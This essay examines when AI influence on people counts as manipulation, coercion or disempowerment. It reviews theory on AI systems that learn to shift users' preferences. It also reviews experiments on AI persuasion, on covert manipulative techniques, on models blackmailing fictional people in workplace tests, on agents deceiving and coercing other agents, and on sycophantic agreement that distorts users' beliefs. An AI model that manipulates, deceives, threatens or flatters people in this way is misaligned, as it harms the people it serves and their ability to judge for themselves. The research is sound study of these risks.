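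One reason to use a person's later goals is that she will have to live with the result. People also often understand what they want better in hindsight. Someone who has been through therapy, for example, may judge it better than she could beforehand. Her new goals are also easy to use, because we can ask her about them. Developers who train language models on people's ratings do something similar, since raters judge an answer after reading it.

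If an AI is judged by a person's later goals, it can shape the goals it will be judged by. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified. An AI that aims at later goals must also predict how its actions will change them, and a manipulator needs the same knowledge.

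### Goals she never had

If we use the goals Ana would have had without the AI, we allow for her learning and changing her mind over the years, but the AI gets no credit for changes it caused. Carroll and colleagues weight the judgments a person would make in each cognitive state by the probability that the person would be in that state at a given time if the AI did nothing. By this standard Ana loses 8 points in the table, because the AI kept her from the contract she would have come to need.

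But people left alone don't always change for the better. If a cult would have recruited Ana, an AI that follows this standard has to serve the goals the cult would have given her. The standard also leaves out the main benefit of a good teacher, which is to give pupils interests they would not have developed by themselves. The standard doesn't protect Derek either, since without the assistant he would have kept his ambition, and by that ambition the assistant should still make him a poet. The AI also can't ask about the goals it needs to know, because nobody ever has them. It might estimate them from similar people who don't use AI, as long as enough of them remain.

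Ideal reflection gives the most attractive account of good advice. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (Byrnes, 2026) considers comparing a person's views with what she would conclude given infinite time and good conditions for thinking. On this account, an AI counsels her if it pushes her towards those conclusions and manipulates her if it pushes her away from them. Facts and sound arguments then usually count as help, even if they change what she wants. The best-known proposal of this kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

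Under this standard, only the outcome of the influence matters. In the table, the AI flattered Ana for months to keep her as a customer, and by luck this moved her closer to what she would have concluded herself. By this standard, the flattery counts as counsel, though most people would call it manipulation.

It also requires the most knowledge. Byrnes asks whether reflection has a well-defined result, whether a person with infinite time would go crazy, and what fraction of people would end up with true beliefs. One commenter on his essay thinks humans are bundles of contradictory desires that don't extrapolate to anything coherent. If so, there are no correct numbers for the last row of the table.

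### Satisfying people by changing them

Suppose a developer rewards an AI only for Ana's monthly satisfaction, judged by whatever goals she has that month. The AI has no connection with her provider. If it leaves her alone, she switches and scores 10 a month. If it spends six months persuading her to change her mind, she delays switching and scores 6 a month during that time, then 12 a month afterwards. The conversations lower her total by 24 points over the six months, then add 2 points every month. An AI that plans more than 18 months ahead will therefore do what the provider's AI does in case 5, and will do so only to satisfy her.

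Carroll and colleagues prove a general version. They say that an AI influences someone's goals if it changes the probabilities of how those goals develop, compared with doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every best way of pursuing it influences the person's goals. Their theorem covers cases with two possible sets of goals, no chance events and a change that can't be undone. If the average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it by some fixed margin, then an AI that maximizes satisfaction as the person feels it at each step has an incentive to cause the change, provided it looks far enough ahead. Any temporary loss of reward from causing the change matters less the further ahead the AI looks.

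A shorter horizon would protect Ana. It rules out slow kinds of influence and makes some others not worthwhile, but it can also make a system ignore harm that comes later. Clickbait raises a user's engagement today and destroys her trust over time, so a system that optimizes only one step ahead will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

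They compare eight objectives. The table applies each to Bob before any influence, with at least three steps to go unless it says otherwise.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | What the AI does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | Bob at each step | Makes him a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | Bob at the end | The same, even with only one step to go |
| Initial reward | Bob at the start | Nothing |
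| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have been without the AI | Nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob at each step, but the AI must not change how his goals develop | Nothing |
| Myopic reward | Bob at the present step only | Nothing |
| Privileged reward | Goals that the designers consider correct | Depends on their choice |
| ParetoUD | Bob with any goals he could come to have | Nothing |

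The real-time objective adds the present Bob's −100 to the later Bob's +100s, which assumes that both use the same scale. They may not, just as a loss of 4 to Ana may not equal a loss of 4 to someone else. The final-reward objective doesn't need this assumption, but its results are worse.

The ParetoUD objective is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, and it avoids choosing a row. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that for every set of goals the person could come to have,

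expected score with the AI ≥ expected score if it does nothing.

Among the policies that pass, the AI chooses one that can't be improved for any set of goals without becoming worse for another. The inequality has the same form as non-obstruction, except that it now also covers goals the AI could produce. Case 5 fails because it leaves Ana worse off by her old goals. Saving her an hour of paperwork on a switch she was already making could pass by both her old and new goals.

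The drawback of this test is that it can rule out everything except doing nothing, as it does in Bob's case and in others where the sets of goals conflict sharply. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system. Their model also has no direct way to express what people think about the change itself. Ana might object to anyone talking her into a new preference, even one she would be content with according to every row of the table.

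### A will with nothing behind it

Byrnes works on how to give goals to brain-like AI systems. He is looking for a precise definition of manipulation that a capable AI couldn't get around by reinterpreting it, but he has come to doubt that a useful one exists.

1. People intuitively treat the will as a starting point, with no cause behind it. If a cause turns up, it seems to take away some of the person's agency. Someone who learns that a hormone from her empty stomach is making her want food may feel a little like its puppet.
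2. The ordinary notions of manipulation and empowerment rest on this picture. If someone deceives Ahmed about what a button does and he presses it, we trace the act to the deceiver's will instead of his. We call a person empowered when her own will can get what it wants.
3. The picture is false. Even a person's deepest desires have causes in her biology and surroundings.
4. A very capable AI will tend to form concepts that match the world. The better it can predict people, the less sense it will see in the idea that some of their actions start with them and others don't.
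5. A desire not to manipulate people, if it depends on this idea, may therefore fail to constrain the AI.

Byrnes considers the reply that people have achieved a great deal despite having the same false picture, just as they can work out a lunar trajectory even though the moon seems to follow us at night. But people calculating a trajectory rely on physics and ignore that impression. An AI that gets good at modelling people may likewise stop relying on the intuitions that contain the notion of manipulation.

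He also points out that people who become skilled at influencing others mostly use the skill and give it a nicer name, such as counsel, inspiration or charismatic leadership. The title *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, for example, avoids the word "manipulate". Similarly, an AI that wanted to follow social norms, avoid manipulation and make paperclips could gradually talk people into norms more favourable to paperclips, and consider this helpful advice.

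Steps 4 and 5 are less secure than step 3. Armstrong thinks the butler who served Petrov breakfast was not a manipulator just because he knew how it would affect Petrov's decision. An AI that can predict Ana's response to both a lie and a true warning can still tell which one is a lie. Byrnes must also show that no workable notion of manipulation remains once we give up the uncaused will, so he examines the proposals one by one.

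### Penalizing every change in values

Max Harms, another AI safety researcher, admits that he can't formally distinguish counsel from manipulation. As a stopgap, he suggested in 2024 penalizing an AI for any difference between a person's values and what those values would have been if the AI had done nothing. He saw that this would discourage even a conversation about the history of philosophy. Byrnes thought the stopgap was worse than Harms admitted, because even plain facts can change what a person wants.

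Harms answered in the comments that he meant terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake, and not the plans she makes to achieve them. When an accident closed the road on his drive home, he took a detour but still wanted the same things. The penalty allows telling someone that a shop is closed, which changes her plan to go there. It forbids intense stories about the suffering of pigs that change how much she cares about pigs, unless they are needed to counteract some other pressure on her values. Byrnes conceded that his objection might have been overstated, but he still doesn't know how to give a brain-like AI a goal as abstract as respecting this distinction.

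The distinction works well for the true warning in case 6. Learning about the hidden cost lowers Ana's score for switching, but she values money and speed as much as before, so the penalty doesn't apply. For the same reason, it doesn't apply to the lie in case 4, which changes only her beliefs, so an AI would also need a rule about honesty. In case 5, the penalty applies if Ana comes to care about loyalty to her provider for its own sake, but not if the conversations merely convince her that the provider's service is better than she thought.

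Harms accepts that the stopgap is bad, but he worries about an AI that warps his values with a series of facts. The pig stories might be true, and someone might be grateful to have heard them. The penalty prevents that kind of moral learning whenever the person wouldn't have done it without the AI.

### Indifference to what people conclude

Another remedy is to let an AI inform people but give it no preference about what they end up wanting. Armstrong's butler was indifferent to Petrov's decision in this sense. Byrnes thinks the approach fits our intuitions well, since nobody would have chosen the information to change a person's desires in a particular direction.

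He objects that an AI indifferent to what people believe after a conversation would probably explain things badly. He wants advanced AI to find important truths, especially about the dangers of AI, and explain them to people. It should be like "a disagreeable nerd" who notices where its listeners are confused and keeps looking for clearer ways to put things. Such an AI would be planning to change what people believe, which often changes what they want too.

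One commenter proposes a compromise in which the AI tries to make people fully understand its evidence and arguments, but not to make them accept the conclusion. If they understand a strong argument but dismiss it because of a bias, the AI doesn't try to get around the bias. In Ana's case, the AI would make sure she understands the rival's hidden cost and then leave the decision to her.

This reply seems to answer much of the objection, because we can often check separately whether someone understands an argument and whether she agrees with it. A teacher can give full marks to a student who explains a theory and rejects it. The two are harder to separate if the AI treats disagreement as a sign that the person hasn't understood. Another commenter notes that a sincere conspiracy theorist also wants his listeners to understand, and may be unable to tell himself apart from Byrnes's nerd.

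### Non-manipulation inside a mind

John Wentworth, also an AI safety researcher, gives what he considers the best argument that a precise notion of non-manipulation exists. General intelligence, he says, probably works by breaking problems into smaller ones and giving each to another instance of the same general problem-solver. An instance working on one subgoal could often do better by taking over the instances working on others. If this happened all the time, the mind couldn't solve anything complicated. Any working general intelligence must therefore have some constraint that stops its parts from hacking or manipulating one another, and there may be a natural solution that very different minds would arrive at. He concedes that the argument doesn't identify the constraint.

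If he is right, Byrnes's step 4 fails. An AI could see all the causes of human behaviour and still have a sound notion of non-manipulation, because it would need such a notion for itself.

Byrnes replies with the example of a wet sweater that he wants to wear in ten minutes. He avoids using enough heat to shrink it because he keeps his larger goal of looking nice in mind while drying it. On his view, no separate part of the mind has to refrain from manipulating another. Wentworth answers that people do lose sight of the larger goal, and that the drying task would tend to draw attention away from everything else. Byrnes agrees that this happens but says people later notice the failure and learn from it.

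Another commenter defends Wentworth's conclusion without assuming separate parts, using the example of a man who needs to buy food. The man may tie a string round his finger as a reminder, but he doesn't consider making himself vomit so that he will be hungrier and buy more. The commenter argues that even if the man works on only one problem at a time, we need to explain why he considers some ways of influencing his future behaviour and not others.

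The argument shows that a capable mind needs some such constraint on its own parts, but it is less clear that the constraint would extend to people. The parts of a mind serve an overall goal, and interference is bad when it gets in the way of that goal. Ana's goals aren't subgoals of the AI's, so the AI could apply the constraint to its own parts and still talk her into anything. She also may not have a settled overall goal to check each influence against.

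Jacob Cannell proposes having AI empower humans. Byrnes understood him to say that an AI would develop a solid notion of not being manipulated itself and then apply it to people. Byrnes objected that an AI that wants paperclips would protect that goal only because losing it would mean fewer paperclips. People who object to manipulation are still finding out what they want, and such an AI has nothing comparable to protect.

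Cannell replied that this wasn't his argument. He does expect powerful AI to seek its own empowerment, because that helps with almost any long-term goal, but he thinks an AI with no other motive would be dangerous. He also denies that empowering someone means never manipulating her, since manipulation may sometimes be the best way to increase her long-term potential. Parents face the same problem with their children. He thinks any approach to alignment has to deal with the fact that people's desires can be manipulated, so this isn't an objection to empowerment in particular. That is a fair defence of his proposal, but it doesn't clarify the distinction between good and bad influence.

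### Choices that have causes and are still one's own

Compatibilists hold that people can act freely even if everything they do has causes. On their view, Ana's choice can be her own if it comes from her desires and reasoning in the right way, whatever caused those desires and that reasoning. This challenges step 2 of Byrnes's argument, because the notion of acting for oneself may never have included an uncaused will.

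Several commenters reply along these lines. One describes deception without mentioning free will, as an AI telling someone falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give her incorrect beliefs, which she then acts on in a way that serves the AI's preferences. Byrnes grants that a confused everyday notion can overlap with a well-defined one, and thinks it pointless to argue about whether they are "really" the same. He adds that Daniel Dennett, who defended compatibilism in a 1984 book, wrote in a new preface in 2015 that perhaps he should have advised giving up the term "free will". Byrnes also says that we can't take a precise definition of manipulation for granted the way we can with socks, though he doesn't claim to have proved that none exists.

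Compatibilism seems to answer the charge of incoherence. In case 4, Ana reasons from a false belief that the AI gave her, and in case 6 from a true one. Both decisions have causes, but knowing those causes perfectly wouldn't erase the difference between the decisions. Case 5 is harder. If the AI changed Ana's endorsements along with her desires, a compatibilist who asks only whether her desires fit together and whether she endorses them must count her new wish as her own. A compatibilist who asks how she came to have the wish, as Christman does, can object to the months of conversation, but must then say which ways of forming desires are acceptable. Even a sound definition doesn't guarantee that an AI will care about it.

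Some commenters would let the person concerned judge what counts as manipulation. She could tell the AI not to manipulate her by her own standards and to report borderline cases. Another commenter expects a clever AI to find methods that he would call manipulation now but not in the middle of the conversation. This raises the same problem for standards of manipulation as for goals, which is whether to use the old ones or the new ones.

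Another proposal lets a person's present views determine which ways of changing her opinions are legitimate. We usually trust our future opinions more than our present ones because we expect to have learned something, but not when we expect to be drunk or deceived. Many people don't want to try heroin even though they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that as a legitimate way to acquire a desire. Under this proposal, a person's old goals can rule out some kinds of change while allowing others. Ana could decide in advance to accept changes that come from accurate information about contracts and reject any that come from conversations meant to keep her as a customer. To apply that rule in case 5, she would have to know the purpose of the conversations.

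## What experiments show about AI influence

Ana may never find out why the provider's AI is so friendly. In an experiment, the researchers know the purpose of the conversation because they wrote the AI's instructions. They can also compare people who talked to the AI with people who didn't, which gives them a baseline without having to argue about what is normal or fair. But most experimenters measure only whether beliefs or behaviour changed, which can't distinguish between Ana's six cases because she stays in all of them.

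### Facts, evidence and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In the treatment group, the model had instructions to persuade participants of a given position. The researchers compared that group's average agreement with that of a control group whom no AI had tried to persuade.

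The average version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the instruction just to be persuasive. Across the eight strategies tested, each additional factual claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

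A rational persuader ought to offer facts and evidence, and the claims have to be true. The more persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and human fact-checkers validated a sample of its ratings. Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62 percent when it was told to use facts and 78 percent under other instructions.

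One of their methods is close to what Klenk means by manipulation, because it chose replies without considering whether they gave the listener a good reason. They trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, had the chatbot draft at least twelve replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest prediction. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

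The false claims may have been a by-product. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Many of the falsehoods in these conversations might therefore not count as deception if deception requires an intention to mislead, but they would count if it is defined by the beliefs that claims produce.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed UK policies by text with either an AI or a human persuader, while a control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Some of the human persuaders were randomly recruited laypeople, the best of whom got £10. The others competed for prizes of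 up to £1,000. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, chose the issues themselves and averaged eight hours of paid research.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
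| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. After the coaching they reached 9.7 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to roughly human message length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Under these limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

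The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

None of this was coercion on an account based on threats or options, because the donors could keep the whole pound without penalty. For the same reason, the experiments can't show that anyone became less free in the negative sense. They are relevant to how well people deliberated. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to evaluate the AI's claims and think of counterarguments.

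They also found that participants could barely detect falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot. Carroll and colleagues had worried that asking people about covert influence might not work because people could be mistaken, and these findings are some evidence that they are. If the AI in case 4 gave Ana a questionnaire after lying to her, she might well report that the conversation was helpful.

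### What remained months later

If a person still holds an opinion long after the conversation, we may be more inclined to call it hers. Between five and ten months after the attitude experiments, 2,782 participants rated the same statements again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared when the researchers gave participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later.

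Earlier experiments followed participants for less time. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. A 2024 experiment, in which conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, followed participants for two months. Hackenburg and colleagues cite that result alongside another in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. If we measure only the change in belief, both count as successful persuasion. Bob, whom the recommendation system could make a conspiracy theorist, would presumably want to know whether an AI was leading him toward conspiracy beliefs or away from them.

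Persistence is only weak evidence of endorsement. People who keep a new opinion may never have reexamined it, and people who return to their old one may have thought the arguments over and rejected them or just forgotten them. The results do count against the suspicion that the AI's speed led people to change their opinions without much thought. Opinions adopted that way tend to fade sooner, but the AI's effect kept at least as large a share of its original size as the human persuaders' effect did (14 percent against 5).

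### Manipulative methods and successful ones

The studies of political persuasion record how much people's views changed and how many of the claims were true, but they don't classify the methods as manipulative or not. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, from Google DeepMind, measures the use of manipulative methods separately from their results. Its nine experiments had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement. One group talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a covert goal, such as getting them to oppose the policy, and instructions to use manipulative techniques. A second group talked to a version that had the covert goal but no instructions to manipulate, and was told not to deceive. A third group read cards instead of talking to the model.

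A language model then searched the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency, and making people doubt their own perception. At least one appeared in 30.3 percent of replies when the instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8 percent when they didn't. The researchers measured results by changes in people's ratings and by what they would do afterwards, such as sign a petition or give up part of their bonus.

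More manipulation did not reliably produce more influence. On policy questions, both versions of the AI changed more minds than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. The AI was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions people already leaned towards. There was less change in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned a group of people. These last results are correlations, so they don't show that the techniques caused the difference.

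Whether the AI manipulated everyone in the second group depends on the definition of manipulation. It pursued a goal these people didn't know about, so it manipulated all of them if manipulation means hidden influence, but only some of them if manipulation means using certain techniques.

The baseline cards in these experiments also favoured one side, so the comparison shows what a one-sided AI adds to one-sided reading. It doesn't show what participants would have chosen if nobody had tried to influence them. We also can't tell whether the AI left anyone worse off by her own goals. The funds and supplements were fictitious, partly because causing real harm would have been wrong, so there is no fact about which one a participant would have been better off choosing.

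### Threats by and against AI agents

In 2024, El-Sayed and colleagues described the coercive capabilities of AI as largely hypothetical. The following year Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested AI systems in invented workplace scenarios that gave them considerable autonomy and put obstacles in the way of their goals. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints Anthropic's summary of the tests. Models from every major developer tested at least sometimes engaged in acts such as blackmail or corporate espionage. In the blackmail scenario, a model could use the threat to prevent an impending event. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to strategic reasoning rather than confusion, and said it knew of no such case outside experiments.

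The people the models blackmailed were fictional, so nobody could give in. Under Nozick's conditions this was at most attempted coercion, whereas Berman's and White's accounts of wrongful threats can apply even if no victim complies. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about when models will make threats, but none about how well the threats would work.

*Inter-Agent Influence* addresses the second question, with another AI as the target. In three of its settings, one agent asks another to approve something that the second agent has grounds to reject under its rules, such as computer code with a security flaw. In a fourth, two agents arrange a meeting for the people they represent. Depending on the run, the influencing agent has instructions to persuade, deceive or coerce. For coercion, it also gets tools that can leave the other agent worse off or make reputational or financial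 harm to a named human more likely. These four settings produced more than 52,000 usable transcripts.

The second column of figures below covers only the runs in which the influencing agent tried its assigned method and followed its other instructions.

| Instruction | Rise in approvals, all runs (points) | Rise where the agent followed its instructions (points) | Got the meeting time it wanted | Ended with no meeting |
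| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persuade | 18.9 | 17.7 | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 31.2 | 35.5 | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 5.7 | 15.0 | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Without any such instruction, the influencing agent got its preferred meeting time in only 2.7 percent of runs. Threats helped it a great deal in this task, but they also often led to no meeting, which was worse for both sides. The rise in approvals is partly due to the experiment's design, because an agent instructed to influence could continue after a rejection, while in the ordinary runs the reviewing agent's first decision was final.

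In a fifth setting, two AI researchers worked side by side, and one of them secretly had the goal of drawing the other into an unproductive line of research. The share of runs in which the other agent changed direction rose by about 21 percentage points when its partner had this goal. The agents tried only persuasion, and neither had authority over the other.

The three kinds of influence were hard to keep separate. In the approval settings, false claims appeared in 57 percent of the conversations under the instruction to persuade, which forbade making things up, and in 42 percent of those under the instruction to coerce. The figures therefore compare instructions rather than pure forms of persuasion, deception and coercion.

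The reviewing agents' explanations make it hard to call the third row coercion. When they rejected a request after a threat, they named the pressure 80 percent of the time and usually added that it had no bearing on the decision. When they approved one, they never gave the threat as a reason. If only the arguments that came with the threats influenced them, Nozick's sixth condition is not met and the threats did not coerce them. The paper also mentions the possibility, familiar from conflicts between people and states, that the arguments let the target give in without appearing to. We would have the same doubt about a human target, but with an AI we must also doubt whether its stated reasons describe what led to its decision, and whether it minds the penalty at all.

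The situation was also artificial, because the researchers told one agent to coerce and gave it tools for punishing its own reviewer. They acknowledge that a serious review process is unlikely to be set up this way, and they did not control for the possibility that the models recognised they were being tested.

Models varied greatly in their willingness to threaten. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every approval run that called for coercion, and in most of those runs they used a tool that put the named human at greater risk. Claude Opus 4.6 expressed a threat in 17 of 2,221 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of 2,240. Because the models had been ordered to make threats, a low figure mainly shows a refusal to obey. The blackmail experiments tested a different question, whether a model would turn to threats when something blocked its goal.

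### Disempowerment in ordinary conversations

Experiments with instructed persuaders don't measure how often anything similar happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In the study, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. For example, someone who cares about a forest but is too busy to write to the planning authority may ask an AI to write for her. If the letter misstates her position, her action doesn't express her values, even though the AI has changed neither her beliefs nor her goals.

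A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as an AI confirming a delusion or a user handing over one personal decision after another. One language model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on a four-step scale. More than 95 percent of these ratings were within one step of a human's.

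Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Severe potential for distorted values or actions was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

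They also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018 percent, users had acted in ways that didn't seem to fit their own values. Some had sent a message the AI wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following an AI's advice don't necessarily return to say so.

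Much of this doesn't resemble case 5, because the AI seldom invented a false story or led users towards a conclusion of its own. Most often, it distorted users' beliefs through flattering agreement with what they already suspected, and they often came back for more. This isn't manipulation by the blue shoes test, because the AI would probably also have agreed with a user who suspected the opposite. It also doesn't fit Garnett's account of subjection to another's will, unless somebody wanted the user to end up with those beliefs. But if a person breaks off a friendship because an AI confirmed a groundless suspicion, the AI has served her badly, judged by her own standards.

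Sharma and colleagues also compared users' ratings in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs were also more likely than average to approve, while those who had acted against their values were less likely. These ratings illustrate the difficulty with Ana's later goals, since people whose beliefs the AI has distorted may be among the most satisfied when asked.

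Developers use ratings of this kind in training. The researchers tested a preference model, which scores an AI's answers so that training can favour the better ones. They used 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, and choosing the highest-scoring answers did not much change how often such replies appeared. So this model did not encourage disempowerment the way raw user ratings might, but it did not reliably prevent it either.

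The definition deliberately leaves out the loss of options. Sharma and colleagues say that even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts from his own values. A provider that locked Ana's account and honestly told her so would not disempower her in this sense, though it would make her unfree under every definition of freedom that includes external obstacles.

### Which definitions could researchers apply?

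None of these studies measured whether a human participant lost options. The meeting and approval settings come closest, because the researchers built them and know exactly what the target agent could do before and after a threat. The existing designs already collect some of the data needed to apply several other definitions.

| Definition | What researchers would have to record | Closest measurement so far |
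| --- | --- | --- |
| Coercion on Nozick's conditions | A credible threat, compliance, and the reason for complying | Threats and stated reasons in *Inter-Agent Influence* |
| Loss of negative freedom | The options open with and without the AI | Nothing for people |
| Non-obstruction | A person's goals, the true value of her options, and her choices with and without the AI | Control groups, without the goals or the values |
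| Manipulation as a set of techniques | Which techniques the AI used | The eight techniques in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* |
| Manipulation as a fixed result (the blue shoes test) | Whether the outcome still depends on where people started | Ratings before and after in both studies by Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Endorsement | What the person thinks once she knows what the AI was doing | Expressions of regret in Sharma and colleagues |

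The blue shoes test would require little more than reanalyzing existing data. In the 2026 experiments, 48 percent of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a human. The AI had the same goal for everybody, but about half of the initial opponents did not end up supporting the policy, so the result still depended partly on people's initial views. It is doubtful that an AI respects anyone's preferences if it passes the test only because it isn't persuasive enough. The test would have to cover what the AI was trying to do as well as what it achieved.

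A test of non-obstruction would also have to judge results by the goals customers had before the AI spoke to them. Suppose researchers recruit customers with Ana's original goals, who value switching to the rival at 10 and staying at 6, and let the provider's AI talk to a random half of them. Without the AI, 80 percent switch, and the average result is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. With the AI, only 50 percent switch, and the average is 8. By their original goals, the AI has lowered these customers' average result by 1.2 points.

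If the rival has a hidden cost that makes it worth only 5, the same choices give averages of 5.2 and 5.5, and the AI has helped. A study that recorded only how many customers stayed would show the same effect in both cases. Even the fuller study would give only an average, which can conceal that the AI obstructed some customers while helping others. It also wouldn't show whether the AI used lies, threats or good advice.

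Endorsement would be the easiest measure to add. In the DeepMind experiments, participants gave their final answers before the debriefing, which included a video and a quiz. Researchers could ask for the ratings again after the debriefing, when participants know the AI's instructions and which of its claims were false. Someone who then returns to her old view has in effect rejected the influence. If she keeps the new one, that is better evidence of endorsement than approval given straight after the conversation. This evidence would still not settle case 5, where the AI may also have changed what Ana endorses.

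## Whether an AI may influence people

The accounts of coercion, freedom and manipulation lead to different rules for an AI that talks to people. Five of them cover most of the ground:

1. The no-threats rule: an AI may influence people in any way short of force and threats.
2. The no-loss rule: it may not leave them worse off by goals they endorse.
3. The inform-only rule: it may inform them but may not aim at what they conclude.
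4. The checked-power rule: nobody should hold unchecked power to influence them, however kindly they use it.
5. The own-good rule: it may steer them for their own good.

### What supports each rule

The no-threats rule follows from Nozick's account of coercion, together with the view that only constraints reduce freedom. An inspector can enforce it from the provider's records, without having to know what anyone was thinking. It also treats adults as responsible for their own beliefs, so no official has to decide which arguments are too persuasive to allow. But the rule allows the AI to lie to Ana, or to talk to her for months until she wants something else. A company that wants to keep its customers would then have a reason to replace its penalties with lies.

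The no-loss rule forbids the lie because it leaves Ana with a worse contract, and the rule applies even to an AI without intentions. It resembles both non-obstruction and London and Heidari's condition on permissible interactions. The word "endorse" matters because, as Prunkl (2023) concludes in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, watching what users do can't show whether a system manipulates them. She argues that we have to find out whether they endorse their decisions after they have had a chance to reflect. Prunkl divides autonomy into authenticity, meaning that a person's beliefs and values are her own, and agency, meaning that she can act on them and has meaningful options. For authenticity, she draws on Christman's idea that a desire is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting critically.

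That takes work, and case 5 shows that the answer may depend on when we ask. The rule also permits harmless lies, such as one that happens to save Ana from the rival's hidden cost. London and Heidari avoid this result by treating their condition as necessary but not sufficient, and by counting deception as a separate wrong.

The inform-only rule comes from Armstrong's proposal that an AI should be indifferent to its effect on a person's decision. The rule removes the AI's motive for manipulation, so designers don't need a list of forbidden techniques or a theory of what Ana wants. But an AI that follows it strictly has no reason to make sure a warning gets through. It also can't bargain, because offering a discount to keep a customer is an attempt to influence her choice.

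Pettit's account of domination supports the checked-power rule. The best argument for the rule is that an AI's good conduct may last only until the next software update, so people need protection that doesn't depend on it. London and Heidari instead say that one party dominates a person when it has enough power over her information or circumstances that she does what it wants, whatever her own values are. This definition is close to the blue shoes test. Pettit would object to a provider having this power even if the provider never used it. The rule's main weakness is that it gives an AI little guidance in a particular conversation. An accountable provider's AI can still lie, and whoever checks the provider gains some power too.

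The own-good rule fits the view that ideal reflection determines what counts as help. London and Heidari give an example in which it seems right. Two friends are talking on a subway platform, and one of them, absorbed in the conversation, steps onto a downtown train although she wants to go uptown. The other pulls her off. London and Heidari think such paternalism is justified only under four conditions:

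1. The person who interferes knows what the other would choose if she were well informed and thinking clearly.
2. She is ignorant of some fact that would lead her to choose it.
3. There is no way to tell her in time.
4. The interference does not burden her more than the mistake would.

They expect these conditions to hold rarely. Someone who interferes is likely to be overconfident about what the other person values, and an AI that steers millions of people would repeat that mistake many times.

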